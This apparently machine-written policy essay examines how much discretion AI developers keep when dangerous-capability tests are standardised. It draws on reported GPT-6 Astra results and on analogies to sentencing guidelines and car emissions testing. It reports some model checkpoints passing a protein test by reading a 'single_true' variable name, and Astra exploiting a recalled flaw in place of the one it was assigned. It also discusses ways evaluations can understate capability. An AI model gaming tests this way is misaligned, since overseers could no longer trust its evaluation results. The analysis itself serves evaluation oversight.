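# Where Developers Keep Discretion When Dangerous Capability Tests Are Standardised

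## What a fixed test method settles and what it leaves open

A dangerous capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, or help a person do it. Most cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI systems that could carry out AI research and act on their own. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these tests before releasing an advanced model, sometimes well before, and use the results to decide how much protection the model needs.

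So far each developer has largely picked its own tasks and its own techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Some governments and research institutes would prefer a fixed method, in which a rule or standard prescribes both. The developer would still choose, say, which version of the model to test or which human experts to compare it with. A common worry is therefore that a fixed method only shifts the developer's freedom to other choices. This is plausible but easy to overstate, because the developer may already have had that freedom before the rule.

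### From a task to a safeguard

The tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how developers usually get from a task to a decision. Developers publish a new model with a system card, which reports on its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 322 virology questions. Each question gives a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the questions, also gave them to 36 virologists, who averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%.

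A company's response to a score over the line depends on its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI does not decide this from a single test. It ran four tests of laboratory know-how, and Astra scored above the line on three. The company treated the model as High as a precaution, adding that studies with people in real laboratories might change that classification. For a High model, OpenAI relies on refusals, blocking dangerous exchanges and banning users who keep probing.

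ExploitBench, the cyber test, uses 41 known security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug, the patch that later fixed it and ordinary debugging tools, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. The score counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice, with five attempts pooled. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

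OpenAI questioned this figure because the flaws were public and Astra might have seen them in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then built a new version of the test from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without giving it hints, and it built working attacks on both.

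OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" cyber threshold based on all this evidence together. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. As a result, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored all its tool use, and at first limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

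Those scores depend on the checkpoint, the elicitation and the scaffold. A model changes throughout its training, so developers test a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at one moment. Elicitation is the prompting, fine-tuning and other techniques that testers use to make a model show the most it can do. A scaffold is the software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. OpenAI's testers gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents for the browser attack, and the first success took 29 hours. The same checkpoint would presumably have fallen far short of that result in a plain chat window.

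### The case for common methods, and the guidance so far

One reason for wanting everybody to test in the same way is that results then become comparable. At present they often are not, even for one model on one test. SecureBio ran its virology questions on a pre-release checkpoint of Astra, left out the questions that the model refused to answer, and got 57.8%. OpenAI's adjusted figure is 63.11%, because it counted refusals as right answers in order to get a cautious upper bound. Both procedures are defensible. Nothing hung on the difference here, with the line at 31%, but a reader trying to rank two companies' models from figures like these would be guessing. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) accordingly gives comparability as a main reason for agreeing practices between institutes. (UK AISI is the British government's AI Security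 Institute, which tests models from several developers.)

The other reason is distrust of developers, or at least caution about them. A developer that picks its own tests can choose ones on which its model does badly, or prompt the model in a way that hides its abilities, and still publish a system card in which every sentence is true. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists freedom from conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test for, among the advantages of outside testers.

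Existing guidance is incomplete. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers, and its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three assessment methods its members use. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one whose risk the developer has already judged. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that was safe enough to release, the assessment can end there. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular ability that experts consider an obstacle to causing harm, such as laboratory skill. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long stretch of a harmless stand-in for an attack, some with the model and some without, and testers measure the difference.

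The Frontier Model Forum is fairly specific about elicitation. It recommends testing versions of the model that rarely refuse, and putting in as much effort as a realistic adversary would. It is permissive about most other things. Developers select the assessment they find most appropriate for each model, and the Forum allows that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". It also leaves for future work the question of when a capability becomes worrying enough to need more safeguards. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still describes setting and evaluating cyber thresholds as a challenge, although by then every member had published a framework covering advanced cyber threats.

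In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, issued tighter guidance. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model, but allows prompts and settings to differ. A prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, so testers who want to know the most a model can do have to adapt their prompts and settings. The Network therefore standardises the procedure for adapting them. Testers divide the questions into three separate sets: a few items, perhaps two to five, for exploring by hand; 70 to 80% for tuning prompts; and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score. Without the split, they would tune their prompts on the same questions used for the final score,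 which would then be too high. They also record every setting they tried and dropped.

The Network's document covers less than its title might suggest. It leaves out the interpretation of results, tests of agents (models that work with tools over many steps), and studies of uplift (how much better people do at a task with the model than without it). Of the two Astra tests above, the virology questions fall within its scope and ExploitBench does not. The Network notes that many of its practices carry over to agents, which it plans to cover next. The document is meant for third-party evaluators and gives developers no instructions. Strictly speaking, then, neither document is a fixed method. An American cyber benchmark of 2026 comes closer to fixing the tasks, while the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to making a method obligatory.

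### Seven choices that stay open

The claim about shifting freedom rests on the fact that a test result depends on many choices, and a rule fixes only some of them. A developer with an interest in the result can still use the others. The developer's latitude is the set of choices that a rule leaves to the developer and that can change the result.

A developer may have reasons to want either result. Crossing a threshold has drawbacks, as Astra's delays show, and OpenAI reports that monitoring the released model takes significant computing power. But developers also sell capability and have reputations to protect, and OpenAI did put its most burdensome cyber label on its own model. The argument assumes only that a developer cares how the test comes out, and it shows only that the developer can use the open choices, not that it does.

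Even if a rule fixes the tasks and the elicitation, developers usually still have at least seven choices: scope, timing, updates, checkpoint, tools, human comparison and how to interpret the results.

Even with a fixed test method, developers choose which models go through the full assessment. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who exempt models trained with less than a certain amount of computing, unless the model has some specialised ability, and models that the developers themselves expect to stay well below the frontier. Developers also choose whether to finish testing before release. Automated benchmarks take days, and a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, so some developers begin a limited release while testing continues. This timing may be safe enough if the concern is misuse by amateurs, since they need wide access. It is more worrying if the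 danger is that somebody steals the weights during training, or that the model does something unexpected inside the company.

In 2024, UK AISI listed changes after a model's release that might call for a new test, including web search, longer context windows and fine-tuning for a particular field. Developers often make such changes, and without a rule on retesting, they decide which ones call for a new test.

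The choice of checkpoint matters because developers don't always test exactly what they release. The Forum advises testing the same model or a very similar one. Some developers are trying out assessing a nearby checkpoint and using automated measurements to confirm that little has changed since, but the Forum considers these techniques unreliable for now. Results also depend on tools, since a model with internet access performs differently on the same task from one without it. According to UK AISI, raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use also changes its measured capability. How much discretion developers keep depends a good deal on how a rule is drafted. UK AISI counts scaffolding as a form of elicitation, so a rule that followed its definition would leave developers less choice over the test setup.

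The last two choices affect how a score is interpreted. OpenAI set its line on the virology test at 31%, the 80th percentile of a particular group of experts. The same group's average was 22%. On another of the four biology tests, about errors in published laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41%, below the 80th-percentile line of 54%. A lower percentile could have made this the fourth test on which Astra crossed the line. The baseline also depends on whether the human participants may use the internet, how long they get and whether they are paid to do well.

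The clearest example of discretion in reading results is OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge, which has sixty multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80%. The model, Astra, refused many of the questions. It scored 63.33% if refusals count as wrong and 90% if they count as right, so whether it crossed the threshold depends on how refusals are scored. To its credit, OpenAI chose the cautious scoring and published both figures, but a rule that fixed only the questions and prompts would have allowed either scoring.

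### Remaining and displaced latitude

When a rule fixes the test method, a developer may still have remaining latitude, which consists of choices that were open before the rule and that the developer goes on using as it did. It may also have displaced latitude, which consists of choices it uses more, or differently, because the rule closed another one. The two can look identical on the day of the test. If a developer is found to have tested a weak checkpoint after the rule comes in, the rule may have pushed it to do so, or it may have tested weak checkpoints before, too.

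An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a model would score 65 if its testers made every choice in the most demanding way, and the developer must add safeguards if the score is 50 or more. Seven choices can each lower the score: the tasks by up to 12 points, elicitation by 10, tools by 6, the checkpoint by 5, the human comparison by 4, the reading of results by 3 and timing by 2. A less demanding human comparison actually raises the threshold rather than lowering the score, but the effect on the gap between them is the same. Scope and updates are left out because they determine whether there is a score at all.

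Together the seven total 42 points. A rule that fixes the tasks and the elicitation eliminates the two largest, leaving 20 points. Suppose two developers, A and B, have equally capable models.

| | Points lost through tasks and elicitation | Points lost through the other five choices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the rule | 22 | 4 | 39 |
| A, after the rule | 0 | 16 | 49 |
| B, before the rule | 22 | 16 | 27 |
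| B, after the rule | 0 | 16 | 49 |

After the rule, A and B look the same because both lose 16 points through the open choices and score just under the line. Only a comparison of results before and after the rule shows that A has displaced 12 points of latitude and B none. If A had left its other choices alone, its score would have risen to 61 and it would have owed safeguards. A's total reduction still fell from 26 points to 16, but displacement made up enough of the loss to leave the decision unchanged.

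Real comparisons are more complicated than this. They need a record of how the developer made its choices earlier, and models and tests change at the same time as the rules. For example, a company may switch scaffolds simply because its new model handles tools better. Developers outside the rule would be a useful comparison, but the industry has few developers of any kind. The effects also don't simply add up, because a poor scaffold lowers a model's score slightly on multiple-choice questions and greatly on ExploitBench.

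### Why a partial rule may still be worth having

A defender of fixed methods can accept all of this and still support them. In the example, a developer willing to make full use of its discretion could keep any model with a true score below 92 under the threshold before the rule, but only models below 70 afterwards. A partial rule does nothing about models slightly over the threshold, but it catches those far over it, which presumably matter most. It also leaves outsiders with fewer choices to watch.

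The defender can add that developers should keep some latitude because tests go out of date so fast. In December 2025 UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By 2026 UK AISI was finding that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided in its own narrow suite was doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing. For Astra, OpenAI retired two cyber tests because models had become too good at them for the scores to be informative, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests described above for the same reason. A rule that named those tests would have required developers to keep running them.

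Some tests also turn out to be broken. OpenAI used to give its models a protein-binding test in which exactly one of five candidates was right, which the models were not supposed to know. Staff reading the transcripts found that some checkpoints had worked this out from a software variable whose name contained "single_true". OpenAI dropped the test, but a developer legally required to use it would have had to continue. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that plans written in advance can fall short because testers often discover an experiment's limits only while running it.

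This is a good argument for letting somebody change the tests quickly, but a weaker one for letting the developer do it. The developer will often be the first to notice that a test has failed, though, because it has the model and the transcripts.

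## What happened when criminal sentencing and car emissions tests were fixed

Shared methods for testing dangerous capabilities are too new for anyone to have compared developers' behaviour before and after their adoption. Two older reforms allow a similar comparison. In the United States, many states and later the federal courts limited how judges could sentence, but mostly left prosecutors alone. In Europe, regulators prescribed how a car must be driven in the laboratory, but left the manufacturer to prepare the car. In both cases, researchers have looked for signs that discretion moved to the decisions the rules left open.

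### The hydraulic thesis

For most of the twentieth century an American judge could choose any sentence within a wide range set by statute, usually without giving reasons, and a parole board decided later when the prisoner went free. Two people convicted of the same crime could get prison in one courtroom and probation in another. From the late 1970s reformers introduced sentencing guidelines to reduce these differences. The usual guideline is a grid, with the seriousness of the offence along one side and the offender's criminal record along the other. The judge finds the cell that matches the case and picks a sentence from its range.

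Before a judge sentences anyone, prosecutors decide what to charge, and they can drop or reduce charges in exchange for a guilty plea, which is how around nine in ten American convictions come about. If a prosecutor charges someone with armed robbery and then accepts a plea to simple theft, a judge who follows the grid for theft complies fully with the guidelines. Anybody who studies only convictions will conclude that the system is working as intended.

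Alschuler (1978), in *Sentencing Reform and Prosecutorial Power*, predicted that reforms of this kind would hand the judge's discretion to the prosecutor. The system would be "every bit as lawless as the current sentencing regime", and only defendants who gave up their right to a trial would benefit from the discretion. His best example was California, where a state parole authority had decided how long prisoners served. Defence lawyers had seen little point in bargaining for a client who was going to state prison anyway, because the authority could undo the deal. Once California abolished that power, Alschuler expected bargains over the length of imprisonment to become common.

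This became known as the hydraulic displacement thesis. Vance (2009), in *Displaced Discretion?*, quotes the comparison behind the name, which likens criminal justice to hydraulic brakes, where pushing down at one point makes the fluid bulge out at another. The thesis predicts displaced latitude, because prosecutors already had the power to bargain and would now use it more, or differently. By the 1980s many researchers took the thesis for granted.

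### Minnesota, Ohio and Washington, D.C.

Minnesota was a good place to test the thesis that limiting judges' discretion shifts it to prosecutors, because its 1980 guidelines were strict with judges but did not regulate prosecutors. They based sentences only on the offence of conviction and the criminal record, gave judges a narrow range of months, and governed whether the offender went to prison at all.

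Miethe (1987), in *Charging and Plea Bargaining Practices under Determinate Sentencing*, compared 1,273 convicted felons from fiscal year 1978 with 1,369 from the first eighteen months under the guidelines and 1,738 from the following year. They came from eight counties that together handled over 60% of the state's felony cases. If the thesis was right, he expected bargaining to become more common and to depend more on the defendant's race, sex, marital status and employment. He also expected both changes to be larger in the later sample, once prosecutors had had time to adapt.

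| | 1978 | May 1980 to Oct 1981 | Oct 1981 to Sept 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the most serious initial charge (scale of 1 to 10) | 3.84 | 4.05 | 3.97 |
| Separate offences alleged per person | 1.63 | 1.70 | 1.91 |
| Felons with a charge dismissed in a bargain | 33% | 32% | 39% |
| Felons with a charge reduced in a bargain | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| Felons with an agreement on the sentence | 56% | 41% | 47% |
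| Felons with any plea bargain | 76% | 65% | 75% |

Bargaining did not become more common overall, and prosecutors did not start filing much more serious charges, as they might have done to gain room to bargain. Miethe estimated that, with other facts about the case held equal, the defendant's social profile affected the chance of a bargain about as much after the guidelines as before. There were exceptions in both directions. Unemployed defendants became less likely to get a deal on the sentence. Single, unemployed, non-white men had been much less likely than others to get one in 1978, but no longer were after the guidelines. Miethe concluded that displacement is not inevitable.

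Some of these figures could still support the thesis. By 1982 prosecutors alleged more offences per person and dismissed charges more often, as we would expect if they were overcharging. Miethe replies that the number of alleged offences influenced dismissals less after the guidelines than before. The county figures are stronger evidence. In 1978, other things equal, a felon in Ramsey County, which contains St Paul, was about 14 percentage points more likely than one in the six smaller counties to get an agreement on the sentence. By 1982 he was 54 points less likely. Over the same period, he went from being 14 points more likely to get a charge dismissed to 37 points more likely. Prosecutors in St Paul may well have started bargaining over dismissals instead of sentences, since a promise about the sentence matters less when a grid largely determines it. But the large counties also adopted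 their own bargaining policies at around this time, so the guidelines may not have caused the change.

Miethe gave less weight to such shifts because he was asking a narrower question, which was whether displaced discretion brought back the social bias that the guidelines were supposed to remove. He found little sign that it did. He acknowledged that his statistical models could miss subtler adaptations, such as the bargaining power that prosecutors gained from a higher mandatory minimum for using a weapon. His samples also contain only convicted felons, so they leave out cases that prosecutors dropped or settled as misdemeanours.

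Later work in places with looser rules found little more. Vance's review describes a 2005 study by Wooldredge and Griffin of over 6,000 suspects in Ohio, where judges could choose a sentence of 36 to 120 months for a first-degree felony, compared with 44 to 52 months for the equivalent in Minnesota. Of the five outcomes they checked, the only clear change was that prosecutors reduced charges more often for defendants who pleaded guilty. Vance also compared 881 felony convictions from before and after Washington, D.C., introduced voluntary guidelines in 2004. He had to collect the original charges from each case by hand, which helps explain why so few people have done this research. He found some changes in plea bargaining but no significant displacement.

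All these studies mainly counted bargains, so they could miss a change if prosecutors struck the same number but offered larger reductions in each. Vance, Bushway and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing the Value of the Bargain*, therefore used the D.C. data again to estimate what a bargain was worth. They worked out the usual sentence for each conviction offence, given the defendant's record and other details. Then they predicted what the same defendant would have received if convicted of the most serious offence originally charged. The difference is the value of the bargain. Bargaining reduced the sentence by an estimated 30% in 266 cases from 2003 and 36% in 263 cases from 2005.

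Vance and colleagues describe this as a modest shift of discretion to prosecutors, which is generous because the difference was not statistically significant. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The method is more important than the result. An earlier comparison by Bushway and another researcher found more charge bargaining in Maryland, which had voluntary guidelines, than in Washington State, which had stricter ones, but bargains changed sentences more in Washington. Counting bargains alone would have suggested that bargaining mattered more in Maryland. The comparison covers only two states at one time, and they may have differed before either had guidelines.

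### The federal courts

The evidence for displacement is stronger for the federal guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. Schulhofer and Nagel (1989), in *Negotiated Pleas Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, studied the first fifteen months and concluded that the guidelines had brought significant order and consistency to charging and bargaining. They published a larger study in 1992, after the Supreme Court had upheld the guidelines. They read 50 to 150 case files in each of three unnamed districts, picked out those that looked odd, and then interviewed prosecutors, defence lawyers, probation officers and, in two districts, judges.

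Prosecutors found several ways around the sentencing grid. They agreed to understate the quantity of drugs and dropped gun charges that carried five extra years. In one case a prosecutor replaced a charge of distributing two kilograms of cocaine with one of using a telephone in a drug crime, which cut the sentence from 63 months to 12. In the district with the most evasion, 19 of 93 usable files showed signs that the parties had got around the guidelines. In another district the files suggested an evasion rate of 8%, though the researchers thought 25% was a credible upper limit. Prosecutors mostly did this because they felt sorry for the defendant or wanted to avoid a trial, often in drug cases where a statute also imposed a mandatory minimum.

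The clearest case of displacement comes from the district that followed the guidelines most closely. Prosecutors there routinely dropped gun charges until 1989, when their chief stopped this. They then seem to have turned to motions stating that the defendant had given substantial help in other investigations, which allow the judge to go below the guideline range. Supervisors examined these motions less closely than plea agreements. In 1989 the motions appeared in about 15% of the district's cases, compared with 6% nationally. One prosecutor said he filed one for a college student who had very little information to offer, because he thought the guideline sentence was too harsh. By 1990 the district's rate was close to the national average again, so the effect may not have lasted.

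This contradicts Miethe less than it appears to. The federal researchers looked for evasion in files that seemed suspicious, so they could find manoeuvres that a statistical comparison would miss, but they could not measure how much bargaining had increased since before the guidelines. Miethe compared periods, which could not show why a particular prosecutor had dropped a particular charge. The rules also differed. Federal drug sentences were often longer than the people applying them thought fair, which gave prosecutors and sometimes judges a reason to cooperate in avoiding them. The D.C. guidelines were voluntary and based on past practice, so prosecutors and judges had less reason to avoid them.

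Even the federal researchers concluded that prosecutors had taken over the judge's discretion in only a minority of cases. This was partly because a probation officer calculated the guideline sentence for the judge from the facts of the case, whatever the two sides had agreed. One prosecutor admitted leaving crack out of a cocaine plea bargain, but the probation officer phoned him to ask about it.

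### European car tests

A manufacturer cannot sell a new car model in the EU until an authority has approved it, and approval includes a test of carbon dioxide emissions. For a long time this test was the New European Driving Cycle, last amended in the 1990s. The car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a prescribed pattern of speeds. Since nearly all the carbon in fuel ends up as carbon dioxide, the result also gave the car's official fuel consumption.

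Every car was tested at the same speeds, but the manufacturer controlled many of the other conditions. It chose the car, its tyres and, within limits, its weight, and it could start the test with a full battery. It also supplied the road-load figures, which the laboratory used to set the rollers' resistance to match air drag and rolling resistance. Lower figures meant less resistance, so the car used less fuel.

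The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, has compared the official figures with what cars use on the road. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), the sixth edition of its study, covers about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The data come from fuel cards, car magazines, company fleets and websites where drivers record each fill-up. On average, new cars emitted about 8% more than their official figure in 2001 and 39% more in 2017. Driving styles vary a lot, but the differences average out in samples this large. People who log their fuel may be unusual drivers, though results from the largest fuel-logging website closely matched those from a panel chosen to represent the German population.

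The table applies that website's gap to the EU average. The figures are in grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre.

| Year | Official average | Estimated average on the road | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Between 2001 and 2017 official emissions fell by 51 grams and real emissions by only 19. Drivers of new cars paid about 400 euros a year more for fuel than the official figures implied, and governments that taxed cars by their official emissions lost revenue.

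Some of the gap has nothing to do with discretion. Gardner Web's *Gap Grows Between European Test and Real-World Fuel Economy* lists the test's mild conditions, including a "cold" start at 85°F, gentle acceleration and long stretches at a steady speed. These conditions would make cars appear more efficient than they are on the road even if every manufacturer behaved identically. But the test was just as easy in 2001, so its mildness cannot by itself explain why the gap grew. Newer technology explains a little of the growth. More cars have air conditioning, which is off during the test. Systems that stop the engine when the car is standing still also save more fuel in the laboratory than on the road.

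Most of the growth appears to come from the way manufacturers used the test. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that road-load figures account for more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and flexibilities in laboratory testing account for more than half. The two estimates come from different studies and may overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Independent organisations also measured road load directly and got higher values than the manufacturers had submitted. The gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model and tested it again, although drivers' habits presumably hadn't changed. Redesigns also bring new technology, so the jumps only suggest that testing was the cause.

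It is less clear that fixing the driving cycle pushed manufacturers' discretion into other choices. The cycle had been fixed since the 1990s, and the other choices had been open all along. The results began to matter more in 2009, when the EU replaced voluntary targets with binding limits and fines. ICCT (2016) found that the gap between official and real-world emissions more than doubled between 2009 and 2015, and it stopped growing around the time manufacturers had met their 2015 target and had some years before the next one. Manufacturers thus seem to have made more use of the choices they already had because the results mattered more. The gap may also have stopped growing because manufacturers ran out of ways to widen it, or because sales of diesel cars, which have a larger gap, were falling. For AI tests, this suggests that making the results legally binding could affect developers'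 remaining choices more than fixing the tasks does.

Competition made the problem worse, because a manufacturer that declared realistic figures had to spend more on engineering to meet the same limit than a rival that declared flattering ones.

The limits still had some effect on real emissions, which fell by 2 grams in the six years to 2007 and by 17 in the ten years after that. Fuel prices and the recession may have contributed, but manufacturers did not meet the limits through testing tricks alone.

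Nearly all of this was legal, or at least allowed under the procedure. Volkswagen, by contrast, admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised the laboratory test and fully switched on the controls for nitrogen oxides, a different pollutant, only during the test. About 11 million cars contained the software. Regulators can deal with a low road-load figure by rewriting the procedure, but that does little against a company willing to break it. Volkswagen's deception came out after researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road.

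### A new procedure, road tests and fuel meters

In September 2017 the EU began replacing the old cycle with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure. The new test lasts 30 minutes instead of 20, covers about twice the distance and reaches higher speeds. It also settles several choices the old test had left open. The test weight now has to reflect optional equipment, the rules for measuring road load are tighter, and the laboratory corrects for electricity drawn from the battery.

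Manufacturers could still declare a higher emissions value than the one they measured. Under the old incentives, none would have wanted to declare a much higher one. But the EU was about to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting level, so a higher starting level would make the targets easier to meet. If a manufacturer's cars measured 110 grams and it declared 120, its target after a 15% cut would be 102 grams instead of 93.5. In July 2018 the European Commission reported evidence that some manufacturers were declaring inflated values. The EU responded by basing the starting level on measured values.

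This is closer to displaced latitude, since manufacturers were using an old choice in a new way. But again, changed incentives mattered at least as much as the loss of other choices. AI developers could face a similar temptation when they compare a new model with an older one, because an inflated score for the old model makes the new one look like a smaller step.

The EU has also added checks outside the approval laboratory. Since September 2019, most new cars have had to pass a road test with portable measuring equipment, but this test covers nitrogen oxides, so it doesn't address the carbon dioxide gap. Tietge and colleagues recommended retesting in-use cars in the laboratory and comparing the results with the cars' declared values. Such checks could also verify the road-load figures, which nobody would otherwise check. The EU's 2019 law on car emissions then required in-use checks.

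The most ambitious addition is the on-board fuel meter, compulsory in all new cars since 2021. It shows how far the official figure is from actual fuel use, whichever choices the manufacturer made to produce that figure. It leaves those choices open, unlike the registration of clinical trials, in which researchers commit to a plan in advance. The law required the Commission to report the gap every year and to consider, in 2027, whether to adjust each manufacturer's emissions for real-world performance from 2030. In the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising*, Peter Mock, ICCT's director for Europe, called for a firmer measure that would penalise manufacturers whose figures are unrealistically low.

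The Commission published its first results from the meters in 2024. Petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel than their official figures, roughly half the gap under the old test. Plug-in hybrids emitted around three and a half times their official value, largely because owners charged them less often than the procedure assumes. The smaller gap for petrol and diesel cars doesn't show that manufacturers became more candid, because a longer and faster test would have raised the official figures and narrowed the gap even if manufacturers had used every choice as before.

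### How far the two cases apply to AI developers

Judges and prosecutors are different people, so a judge who loses discretion to a guideline cannot take over the prosecutor's. Displacement happens only if prosecutors want to do what judges no longer can, and in the federal drug cases they often did. Miethe thought Minnesota's prosecutors held back because they dealt daily with judges and defence lawyers, followed informal office policies, and expected that their own powers might be regulated next.

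A carmaker chooses the car, measures the road load and declares the result, with the same interest at each step. An AI developer likewise chooses the checkpoint, the scaffold and the human comparison, and usually interprets the score. If a rule fixes one of these choices, the developer can compensate through another without persuading anyone outside the company. Minnesota is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would not use their remaining choices this way, though the prospect of further regulation might restrain them too.

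Car emissions tests are a better comparison than criminal sentencing, but they may make the problem look worse than it is. Until 2018, carmakers had a strong incentive to report low emissions. AI developers' motives are more mixed, since they also sell capability. Carmakers also had two decades to learn the weak points of one unchanging test, whereas capability tests go out of date within a year or two.

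In another respect, AI is harder to check than cars. ICCT could detect the gap because millions of people buy fuel and some record how much they use. Ordinary use of an AI model reveals very little about whether it could help somebody make a pathogen, because hardly anyone tries to make one. The closest substitute is probably to repeat the measurement, as the independent organisations did with road load. An outside tester could repeat a developer's capability test with a better scaffold or a later checkpoint, but would need the developer's permission for most unreleased models.

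## The American cyber benchmark of 2026 and the choice to take part

In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a government test for dangerous cyber capabilities, with tasks that developers would neither write nor see in advance. The order takes the choice of tasks away from developers more completely than a published standard could. But it leaves them free to refuse the government access to an unreleased model.

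### What the order provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The Defense Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The three departments only have to consult the Commerce Department, which had signed the government's earlier testing agreements with AI companies. The benchmark does not cover biological weapons.

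A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model". The wording is unclear about who sets the threshold. The three departments are to determine it, but the NSA's director then makes "such a determination" in consultation with other officials. Commentators generally take this to mean that the director decides which models reach the threshold, but it could also mean that the director sets the threshold.

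The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, which get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

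Nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use these provisions as a basis for licensing, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The clause is thus narrower than the ban on licensing that some commentators take it to be.

### An unpublished framework

A White House official told the news site Axios that the framework was complete by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Even so, the White House showed the framework only to invited companies and had not published it by mid-October.

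Outsiders therefore rely on leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, describes a framework for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself. A covered model must also be state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but one person familiar with the briefing said that the framework doesn't clearly define either criterion. Submitted models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, while a mix of officials reviews them.

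Developers have publicly discussed only one review, that of GPT-6 Astra. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model before release. He called the process productive and noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities at launch, but its own safety framework already gave it reason to, so we can't tell from the restrictions whether the government's review changed anything.

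### What stays with the developer

Refusing to take part is the most obvious way to avoid the test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. Developers could also refuse government testing before the order, so they are keeping a freedom they already had. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, access to major new models, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A hidden test might make refusal more tempting, because a developer can no longer predict the result, but there is no public sign of this so far.

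Developers can also leave the framework by publishing a model's weights. It reportedly excludes open-weight models however capable they are, whereas some other rules set their scope by the computing power used in training. The exclusion is strange for a cyber test, because developers cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open models. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

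A developer that takes part still has some choice over which version of its model to submit. Officials reportedly asked companies for models as close to launch-ready as possible, which should discourage them from submitting an early, weak checkpoint. It is not publicly known who decides what is close enough, or whether a model that improves after the review needs a second review.

How the NSA accesses a model could matter as much as which checkpoint it tests. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that the NSA might use a model through a service the company controls, or run a version inside a government system. If the company controls the service, its safeguards could block some of the tasks and lower the score. UK AISI tested two American models in July with key cyber safeguards turned off, but the order does not require this.

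The 30 days depend on the developer's schedule. If a company plans to give its model to the first partners on 1 October, the government can have it from 1 September at the earliest. If the company hands it over on 20 September and keeps to its release date, officials get 11 days, and the company has still met the order's voluntary terms. The order does not extend the period if the review is unfinished. The period ends when the first partners get the model, and the company's staff may have used it for months by then.

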